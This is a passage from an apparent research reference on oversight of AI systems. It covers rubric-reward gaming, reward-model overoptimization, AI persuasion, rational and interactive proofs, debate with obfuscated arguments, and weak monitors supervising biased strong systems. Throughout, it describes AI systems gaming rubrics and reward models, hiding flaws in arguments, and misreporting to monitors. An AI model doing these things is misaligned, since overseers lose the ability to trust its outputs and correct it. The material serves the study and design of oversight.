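The longest rubrics gave the best results on research tasks, where a good answer has to cover many points, while the shortest did best on examinations. Mei and colleagues describe the research scores as rising steadily with length, but rubrics of 15 to 25 criteria did worse than the shortest ones. The comparison doesn't show whether longer rubrics are easier to game, because it measures how well the model performed rather than the gap between its rubric score and its true quality.

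More detailed criteria may also cause scoring mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge had given undeserved credit. In 36 percent of them, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some. This suggests that compound criteria are hard to apply, but we would need to know what share of all criteria were compound to establish that.

In a separate experiment by Mei and colleagues, a model with 30 billion parameters wrote its own scoring rubrics, trained on them, and then wrote new ones for the next round. Its average score on research tasks collapsed from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training failed in the fifth. Mei and colleagues stop training their final models after two or three rounds and recommend watching for an increase in extreme rubric scores, which appeared one round before the collapse.

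### Different weights

An uneven rubric can lead a system to sacrifice the qualities with the fewest criteria. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat answers into five qualities, including factual reliability and communication style. As a model's total rubric score rose during training, its score on the conciseness criteria fell. The rubric gave much more weight to the qualities that improved than to those that stagnated or declined.

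Xia and colleagues then gave every quality in a rubric equal influence, however many criteria it had. They averaged results over the last third of training, when gaming usually appears. This change raised the model's score from 67.4 to 72.5 on a chat benchmark and from 40.7 to 49.7 on a science examination with known answers. In medicine, where the criteria were already spread more evenly across qualities, the score rose only from 53.8 to 55.7. So a developer who adds ten criteria about thoroughness may also need to raise the weight on brevity.

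Other changes to the weights did not help. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, reweighting the medical criteria barely changed appropriateness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to criteria that only some of a model's answers met. This did slightly worse than leaving the weights alone. They suggest that it may concentrate training on the criteria that the model is learning to game.

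Their own method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. They trained models on scores from GPT-4o-mini and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check answers to 1,000 medical and 368 science questions from other sources. Without the method, the medical score from the training judge rose to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and then fell. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores over the last third of training for an 8-billion-parameter model.

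| Criteria left out at each step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

In medicine, leaving out 60 percent was slightly worse than leaving out none.

Yang and colleagues show that leaving out criteria at random, like redrawing secret weights, doesn't change which answers score best on average. They suggest it works by adding noise, which slows the learning of shortcuts that depend on a single criterion. If so, it delays gaming more than it prevents it. The model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points when none were. An advantage remained after two full passes through the training questions, though they ran each condition only once.

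They also found that it helps to leave out similar criteria together. If a rubric has two criteria about clear organisation and only one is left out, the other still rewards the same shortcut. Similar criteria can protect an evaluator when an output has to satisfy both, but in a weighted sum they can reward the same shortcut twice.

### Larger systems against the same judge

If more capable systems are better at gaming their evaluators, the gap between score and quality should widen as models grow. Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of model against the same judge and rubrics. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the two judges' scores differed late in training and how far the stronger judge's average score had fallen from its peak, with no criteria left out.

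| Parameters | Medicine: gap | Medicine: fall | Science: gap | Science: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.0 | 3.5 | 48.1 | 15.9 |
| 4 billion | 46.9 | 4.7 | 46.6 | 21.6 |
| 8 billion | 40.3 | 3.0 | 37.2 | 17.1 |

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of new credit that was undeserved started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points at every size. The gap narrowed as the models grew, but the fall from the peak showed no clear trend with size.

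In these experiments, larger models did not exploit the scorer's errors more. This is possible even if they search better, because a stronger search can find better outputs as well as larger scoring errors, as the selection calculation showed. But all of these models are small compared with leading systems, and parameter count is only a rough measure of capability. A much stronger system might find errors that none of these models could find.

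### Larger learned scorers

The best-known evidence that a more complex scorer can be harder to game comes from reward models, which predict human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the size of the reward model while keeping the system under training at 1.2 billion parameters and the reward model's data at 90,000 examples. To measure true reward cheaply, they used a fixed "gold" model in place of people.

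Let *d* measure how far optimization has moved the system from its starting point. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) With reinforcement learning, true reward roughly followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

True reward rises to a peak and then falls, even while the reward model's score keeps rising. The same α fitted reward models of every size, but β was smaller for larger models, so true reward peaked later and higher. For example, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, true reward peaks at 1.36, when *d* is 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and delays it until *d* is 4.5.

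*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines the amount of training data more closely than earlier work. The experiments used reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion. The amount of training data, *M*, ranged from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on √(log *M*) fitted the results well at all three reward model sizes. If reward is proportional to √(log *M*), the 500-fold increase in data across this range raises it by only about 40 percent.

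The size of an AI judge does not reliably predict how accurately it applies a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of their three leading models on answers from an untrained system. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1 percent of medical criteria, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 90.4 percent. A 30-billion-parameter model from another company agreed on only 61.9 percent.

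Experiments with a gold model also leave out the mistakes of the people whose ratings a reward model learns from. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, human verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with true correctness. A larger reward model might predict those verdicts better, but it would then reproduce the evaluators' mistakes more closely.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, who included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. This was true even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

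This is weaker evidence about scoring than the error rates Wen and colleagues measured, because a measure of persuasion does not show whether people's new opinions are more accurate than their old ones. An evaluator who approves a wrong answer has made a mistake, but somebody who changes her mind in a conversation may have learned something true. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the factual richness of a model's messages mattered more than the model's size or its use of personal information.

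The result may still matter for an evaluator with little time. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI systems' advantage to supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. A reviewer with ten minutes might receive more supporting material than she can check, but the experiments did not test how well people check claims.

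### Capability, evaluator and rule together

None of these experiments independently varied all three of the system's capability, the evaluator's limits and the rule's complexity. Wen and colleagues used one level of evaluator ability. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the judge and, with the weak judge, the size of the system, but not the length of the rubric. Mei and colleagues varied rubric length for a single model size and measured performance rather than gaming. Gao and colleagues held the system's size fixed when they varied the reward model's size.

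If complexity stops weak manipulators but helps strong optimizers, replacing a short rubric with a long one should narrow the gap between score and quality for a weak system and widen it for a strong one. Testing this requires at least two systems and two rubrics, with the same evaluator and an independent measure of quality. Repeating the test with a second evaluator would show whether the result depends on the evaluator's limits.

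The evaluator's time would also need to stay fixed as the rubric grew. In the criterion model, adding criteria does the most harm when it leaves a person less time for each one. An AI judge may have a similar problem when it marks all of a rubric's criteria in a single pass, as it did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. These experiments do not show how the judge's accuracy changes as the rubric gets longer.

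## Procedures that make the evaluator's own choice simple

An evaluator who accepts or rejects an AI system's claims is also making a choice, and a developer can try to make that choice easy. Obvious dominance then becomes a test of whether her choice is simple, treating her as the player who reasons poorly.

### Accepting or rejecting a claim

Suppose an AI system claims that a program is correct, and the reviewer has to accept or reject the claim. The payoffs and calculations below are original to this reference.

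| | Claim is correct | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −4 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

Neither accepting nor rejecting is obviously dominant. The reviewer might lose 4 by accepting when she would lose nothing by rejecting, but she might also gain 1 by accepting. Neither choice is dominant even in the ordinary sense, since each is better in one column. Better reasoning about the two cases would not help her, because she lacks the information to tell which one she is in.

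A perfect check passes every correct claim and no false ones. With such a check, the evaluator is certain to gain 1 if she accepts a claim that passes and certain to lose 4 if she accepts one that fails, so the right choice is obviously dominant in both cases. She does not need to know how the check works or how capable the system is.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check passes any false claim at most 1 percent of the time, whatever the system does. Accepting a claim that passes is no longer obviously dominant, because obvious dominance depends on the worst result that chance allows, and a claim that passes may still be false. But the reviewer can limit her average loss by accepting only claims that pass. She loses at most 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 on average when a claim is false and nothing when it is correct, so no strategy the system uses can push her expected payoff below −0.04.

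That limit applies before she runs the check. She can't use it alone to work out how likely a claim is to be true once it has passed, because that also depends on what share of the system's claims were true to begin with. The table assumes that the check passes every correct claim and exactly 1 percent of false ones.

| Share of all claims that are correct | Share of passed claims that are correct | Average payoff per claim submitted |
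|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 50% | −0.03 |
| 0.1% | 9% | −0.039 |

When only one claim in a thousand is correct, about ten of every eleven that pass are false. The average loss stays below 0.04 because so few claims pass. With these payoffs, the reviewer gains from accepting passed claims only if at least 80 percent of them are correct, which requires about 4 percent of all the system's claims to be correct. If the share is lower, she would do better to reject everything.

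The 1 percent limit must hold for every false claim, including the ones a strong system would choose. A reviewer who overlooks faults in 1 percent of ordinary programs does not meet this limit, because the system can search for the programs she misjudges. A check can resist that search if it makes fresh random choices after the system submits its claim, as a random audit does.

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If a system can submit the same false claim 100 times and needs it to pass only once, it succeeds 63 percent of the time, and the reviewer's expected loss rises to about 2.5. She can compensate by requiring each claim to pass several independent checks. Two such checks reduce the chance that a false claim passes on one attempt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

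### When the auctioneer might cheat

Bidders face a similar difficulty when they cannot see whether an auctioneer is following the rules. Li's second theorem covers the promises that each participant can check for herself, but not the auctioneer's motives. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) adds those motives in a model where the auctioneer communicates privately with each bidder and can break the rules as long as everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation".

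In a second-price auction, the auctioneer can overstate the second-highest bid to the winner, who can't tell because a rival might really have bid that much. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by cheating in any way that no single bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, which the auctioneer cannot misreport to her. An ascending auction can be credible even though the auctioneer could invent rivals, because each fake bid above the reserve price (the lowest price the auctioneer will accept) might drive out the last real bidder and lose the sale.

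Akbarpour and Li study auctions that maximise revenue and charge only the winner, with bidders whose values are independent and follow the same distribution. Among these, the first-price auction is the only credible sealed-bid format. Under some technical conditions, the ascending auction is the only one that is both credible and strategy-proof, so no sealed-bid auction in this class can be both. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that if only the seller knows what the item costs her, the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, although an ascending auction can still achieve the optimal result.

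A faulty program that passes the reviewer's tests also has an innocent explanation, because a correct program would have passed them too. But the auction remedies do not help her, since she does not know whether the program she received is correct. A winning bidder knows what she has received, what it is worth to her and what she paid. Only the other bids are hidden from her, and a designer can choose rules that give the auctioneer no reason to lie about them.

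Li's theorem does not help her either, because it assumes the planner knows which outcome he is choosing. To tell a faulty program from a correct one, she needs to ask for something that a system making a false claim could rarely provide.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover who may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier accepts a false claim with only a small probability, whatever the prover does. This second property, called soundness, provides the kind of limit that the reviewer used above.

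Suppose an AI system claims that two recordings differ, but the reviewer cannot hear any difference. She chooses one by tossing a coin where the system cannot see it, sends the system a fresh copy of that recording, and asks which one it is. If the recordings are identical, the system can do no better than guess, and its chance of being right seven times in a row is 1 in 128. If they differ and the system can tell them apart, it gets every answer right. The reviewer only has to compare the answers with her coin tosses, which she can do without error.

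The system's capability does no harm here, because soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover needs that capability to answer the questions. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) traces the research that followed from this idea, which led to a proof that interactive proofs cover every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, even if the computation would take enormously long.

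A claim needs an exact meaning before a system can prove it. "This program correctly sorts every list of up to a thousand numbers" has one, but "this summary is fair" does not. A developer could write a precise definition of fairness and ask for a proof that the summary meets it. But the proof would not reveal what the definition left out, so a system could still exploit an omission, as it can with a rubric.

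### Rational proofs

Azar and Micali replace the prover that might do anything with one that maximises its expected reward. The verifier sets the reward so that the true answer earns the most on average, instead of checking the answer. Azar told MIT News that cheating gets a prover caught in a classical interactive proof but paid less in a rational proof.

Suppose an evaluator has a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables and wants to know what fraction of the possible settings make it true. There are too many settings to try, so she asks an AI system for the fraction. She then draws one setting at random and records an outcome of 1 if it makes the formula true and 0 if it does not. The reward is

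1 − (outcome − report)².

Azar and Micali pay twice this amount, but the best report stays the same. The table shows the rewards when the true fraction is 0.3.

| Report | Reward if the outcome is 1 | Reward if the outcome is 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The average reward is 0.79 − (report − 0.3)², so the system earns the most on average by reporting 0.3. The evaluator learns the fraction from the report, provided that the system can work it out and maximises its average reward. She could learn almost nothing about it from her single random setting.

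Honesty is dominant here because ordinary dominance averages over chance. Honesty is not obviously dominant, because an honest report might earn only 0.51, while a report of 0.5 is certain to earn 0.75. A person who dislikes risk, or who has trouble with averages, might well choose 0.5. A system that can find the true fraction and maximises average reward would report that fraction. An evaluator who faces a capable system can therefore use mechanisms that a limited participant might misplay.

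Azar and Micali show that this freedom lets her settle counting problems like this one through a rational proof with a single message from the prover. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, classical one-message proofs cannot settle all such problems. If the two sides can exchange many messages, both kinds of proof can settle the same problems.

The evaluator still has to correctly judge the one case she draws. Suppose she asks how often a program fails on random inputs, and the true rate is 0.3, but she overlooks half of the failures. She will record a failure 15 percent of the time, so the system earns the most by reporting 0.15. (This calculation is this reference's own.) The reward encourages the system to predict her verdict honestly, and that prediction differs from the truth whenever her verdicts are biased.

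#### Small lies cost little

A slightly wrong report lowers the average reward very little. A formula with 20 variables has about a million settings, so misstating the number that make it true by one changes the reported fraction by about a millionth and the average reward by about a trillionth. But if just over half of the settings make the formula true, that error could reverse the answer to whether most of them do.

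*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) points out that a prover with so little to lose may "get lazy" and return a default answer without computing anything. Researchers therefore measure a proof's "utility gap", the payment a prover loses by deviating. Requiring a large loss for every inaccurate message is too demanding, so the paper requires one only when the verifier reaches the wrong yes-or-no answer.

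A designer can widen the gap by increasing the rewards. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) explains that the gap grows in proportion to the payments, so multiplying every reward by a thousand multiplies the loss from a lie by a thousand. This could persuade a prover that has to pay for its own computation to report honestly. It helps less in training, where a system has to learn from noisy rewards. In the example, a report of 0.31 lowers the average reward by 0.0001, while the reward for an honest report varies by 0.4 depending on which setting the evaluator draws. Scaling up the rewards increases the loss and the variation by the same factor.

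Several rounds of questions make the problem worse, because a prover might lie in one round to earn more in the next. Azar and Micali prevent this by making the later rewards add up to less than the smallest amount a prover can lose by lying now. If that smallest loss is a thousandth of the full reward, the second-round reward can be only about a thousandth of the first, and the third only about a millionth. The prover then has very little reason to answer the later questions carefully.

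### Debate and hidden flaws

Many outputs are too complicated to specify exactly or to judge from one random case. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for such outputs in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large software change. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's production system uses a different version. The human judge only has to look up which version the production system uses, which she can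 check almost perfectly without understanding the rest of the change.

Irving and his co-authors proved that a limited judge could use a debate to settle much harder problems than she could solve alone. Their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw in a false argument.

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent can run a standard test and quickly learn that the number is not prime, which means at least one interval must contain a factor. But finding that interval would require factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that, so the opponent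 can only guess which interval to dispute.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. If one subclaim in ten is false in each of five rounds, an opponent who guesses will trace the error to its source about once in 100,000 debates. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had emerged naturally in debate experiments. They resemble the financial products that a bank fills with bad mortgages, except that the dishonest debater does not need to know where the flaw is.

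An earlier method by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the software change, that would mean documenting why every part works. This gives up much of the benefit of debate, which is that the two sides need to examine only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

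In the newer method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one system, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only has to state probabilities.

1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
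3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover earns the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one. The estimator receives the opposite amount.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat the process from step 2.
5. In the last round, a person judges a small question directly, and her answer takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

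The available rewards grow from round to round, so an honest prover that exposes an error late in the debate can recover what it lost earlier.

Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, and neither system can tell which one is false. The estimator can reject the original claim while saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be it. It then gives each subclaim a 90 percent probability of being true, so if the prover picks a true one, the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find, whereas in the original form of debate it would usually win.

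#### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If a conclusion requires all ten subclaims to be true, the estimator can reject it by claiming that one of them is false but that it doesn't know which. An honest prover knows this is wrong, but it can point to an error of only 10 percentage points in the estimate for any single subclaim.

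Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. When a conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. Now suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is only 4. A dishonest estimator who rejects this conclusion has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, which gives the honest prover a larger error to exploit.

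Stability also determines how quickly training can work. With ten subclaims in each of five rounds, ordinary debate with random challenges needs about 100,000 debates to catch one flaw. Ignoring constant factors, prover-estimator debate with a ρ of 4 needs about 1,000 to give a useful training signal. The new method doesn't help with a mathematical proof in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might instead write such steps in a form a computer can verify.

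A July 2026 revision changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the original main theorem. The new definition uses each subclaim's probability separately instead of its probability given the others.

#### What the theorem guarantees

If the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average reward against any estimator, however powerful. Conversely, for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low unless the prover's answers are usually correct. This second guarantee does not require stability. The method rejects correct answers that only unstable arguments support, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

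The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if each round has few subclaims. The limit on its size contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build it with a procedure that requires the true answers in advance, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

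The guarantee is an average over many questions. The judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate, so the reviewer cannot treat a win as a passed check with a 1 percent error rate. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds to the prover's strategy, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. With the payoffs above, the reviewer needs at least 80 percent of the answers she accepts to be correct, so ε can be at most 0.04.

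The conditions for that result are strict. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim on all but at most a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the depth of the debate, and the argument must be stable on all but at most the same fraction. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, that fraction is about one question in 100,000. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so debate may work well without them, though for reasons outside the theorem. The application to the reviewer is this report's own.

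The theorem also assumes that the person answers the last question correctly. If she makes a consistent mistake there, the debaters score higher by predicting her mistake than by predicting the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

Experiments suggest that simpler forms of debate can help a limited scorer, although they do not test the theorem's conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite several in which debate between language models made another model's judgements more accurate on standard test questions. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zachary Kenton and co-authors, in which a second model criticised the first before an AI judge set the training reward. This reduced reward hacking.

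### A weak monitor that sets permissions or rewards

A person who doesn't have time to judge even the last step of every debate could instead ask a weaker AI system that she trusts more to supervise a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues add such a monitor to the model they used for sandbagging. The strong system now sets a dial, whose right setting θ is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its bias *b* makes it prefer θ + *b*. The monitor cannot see θ or set the dial, but it can see *b*, perhaps by reading the strong system's reasoning. The monitor's own bias *w* makes it prefer θ + *w*. Everyone's loss is the squared distance between the actual setting and the one they prefer.

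The person can give the monitor one of three powers:

- Permission. The monitor either lets the strong system choose any setting or fixes the dial at 0.5.
- Delegation. The monitor chooses which settings to allow, for example by imposing a maximum.
- Rewards. The monitor changes how much the strong system earns at each setting.

A monitor that controls rewards can cancel any amount of the strong system's bias. If the strong system's bias *b* is 0.3 and the monitor's bias *w* is 0.1, the monitor reduces the strong system's reward by 0.4 for each unit on the dial. The strong system then sets the dial 0.1 too high on every job, which matches the monitor's own bias. The table uses the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues to show the person's average loss when the monitor's bias is 0.1.

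| Monitor's power | Strong system has no bias | Strong system has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0 | 0.090 |
| Delegation | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The monitor always benefits from having more power, but the person may not. If the strong system is unbiased, a monitor that controls rewards makes the result worse by imposing its own bias. With these numbers, permission is best when the chance that the strong system is biased is below about 9 percent, rewards are best when it is above about 12 percent, and delegation is best in between. The monitor's interests can also differ from the person's under permission, where the monitor lets the biased system choose freely, for a loss of 0.090, although fixing the dial at 0.5 would reduce the person's loss to 0.083.

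#### Keeping the monitor honest

Bergemann and colleagues then let the person restrict which rewards the monitor can choose. Each option on the monitor's menu exactly cancels one possible bias of the strong system, so choosing an option amounts to reporting that bias. Each option also rewards two extreme settings, one well above 1 and one well below 0, and forbids every other setting outside the normal range. If the monitor reports the bias correctly, the strong system sets the dial to θ and has no reason to choose an extreme.

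Suppose again that the strong system's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. If the monitor reported a bias of 0.2, the strong system would set the dial 0.1 too high on most jobs, which is the setting the monitor prefers. But on the tenth of jobs where θ is above 0.9, the strong system would set it to the upper extreme. If that extreme is 1.8, the monitor's average loss from misreporting is 0.056, compared with 0.010 from honesty. The monitor therefore does better by reporting honestly, and the person gets the ideal setting on every job, even though both AI systems are biased and she knows neither bias.

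This result needs strong assumptions:

- the monitor sees the strong system's bias exactly;
- the person knows an upper limit on the size of the monitor's own bias;
- every loss is a squared distance;
- the extreme settings are available, and the strong system responds to rewards exactly as the model predicts.

The monitor's honest choice may also be hard for a weak system to recognise. This point and the calculation that follows are this reference's own. The monitor loses 0.01 on every job if it reports honestly, but if it reports 0.2 it loses nothing on nine jobs out of ten. The best result of misreporting is therefore better than the result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant. Although the monitor is the weaker of the two systems, it has to average over all the jobs to see that honesty gives it a smaller average loss. Only an unbiased monitor has an obvious choice, because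 an honest report gives it the setting it wants every time.

An honest monitor can also make mistakes. If it misreads a bias of 0.3 as 0.2, the strong system jumps to the extreme setting on a tenth of jobs, and the person's average loss is 0.081. With a plain charge and no extreme settings, the same mistake would leave her with a loss of only 0.010. The extreme settings that deter a biased monitor therefore make the loss from an honest misreading about eight times as large, and the person would do almost as well to fix the dial at 0.5 and not use the strong system.
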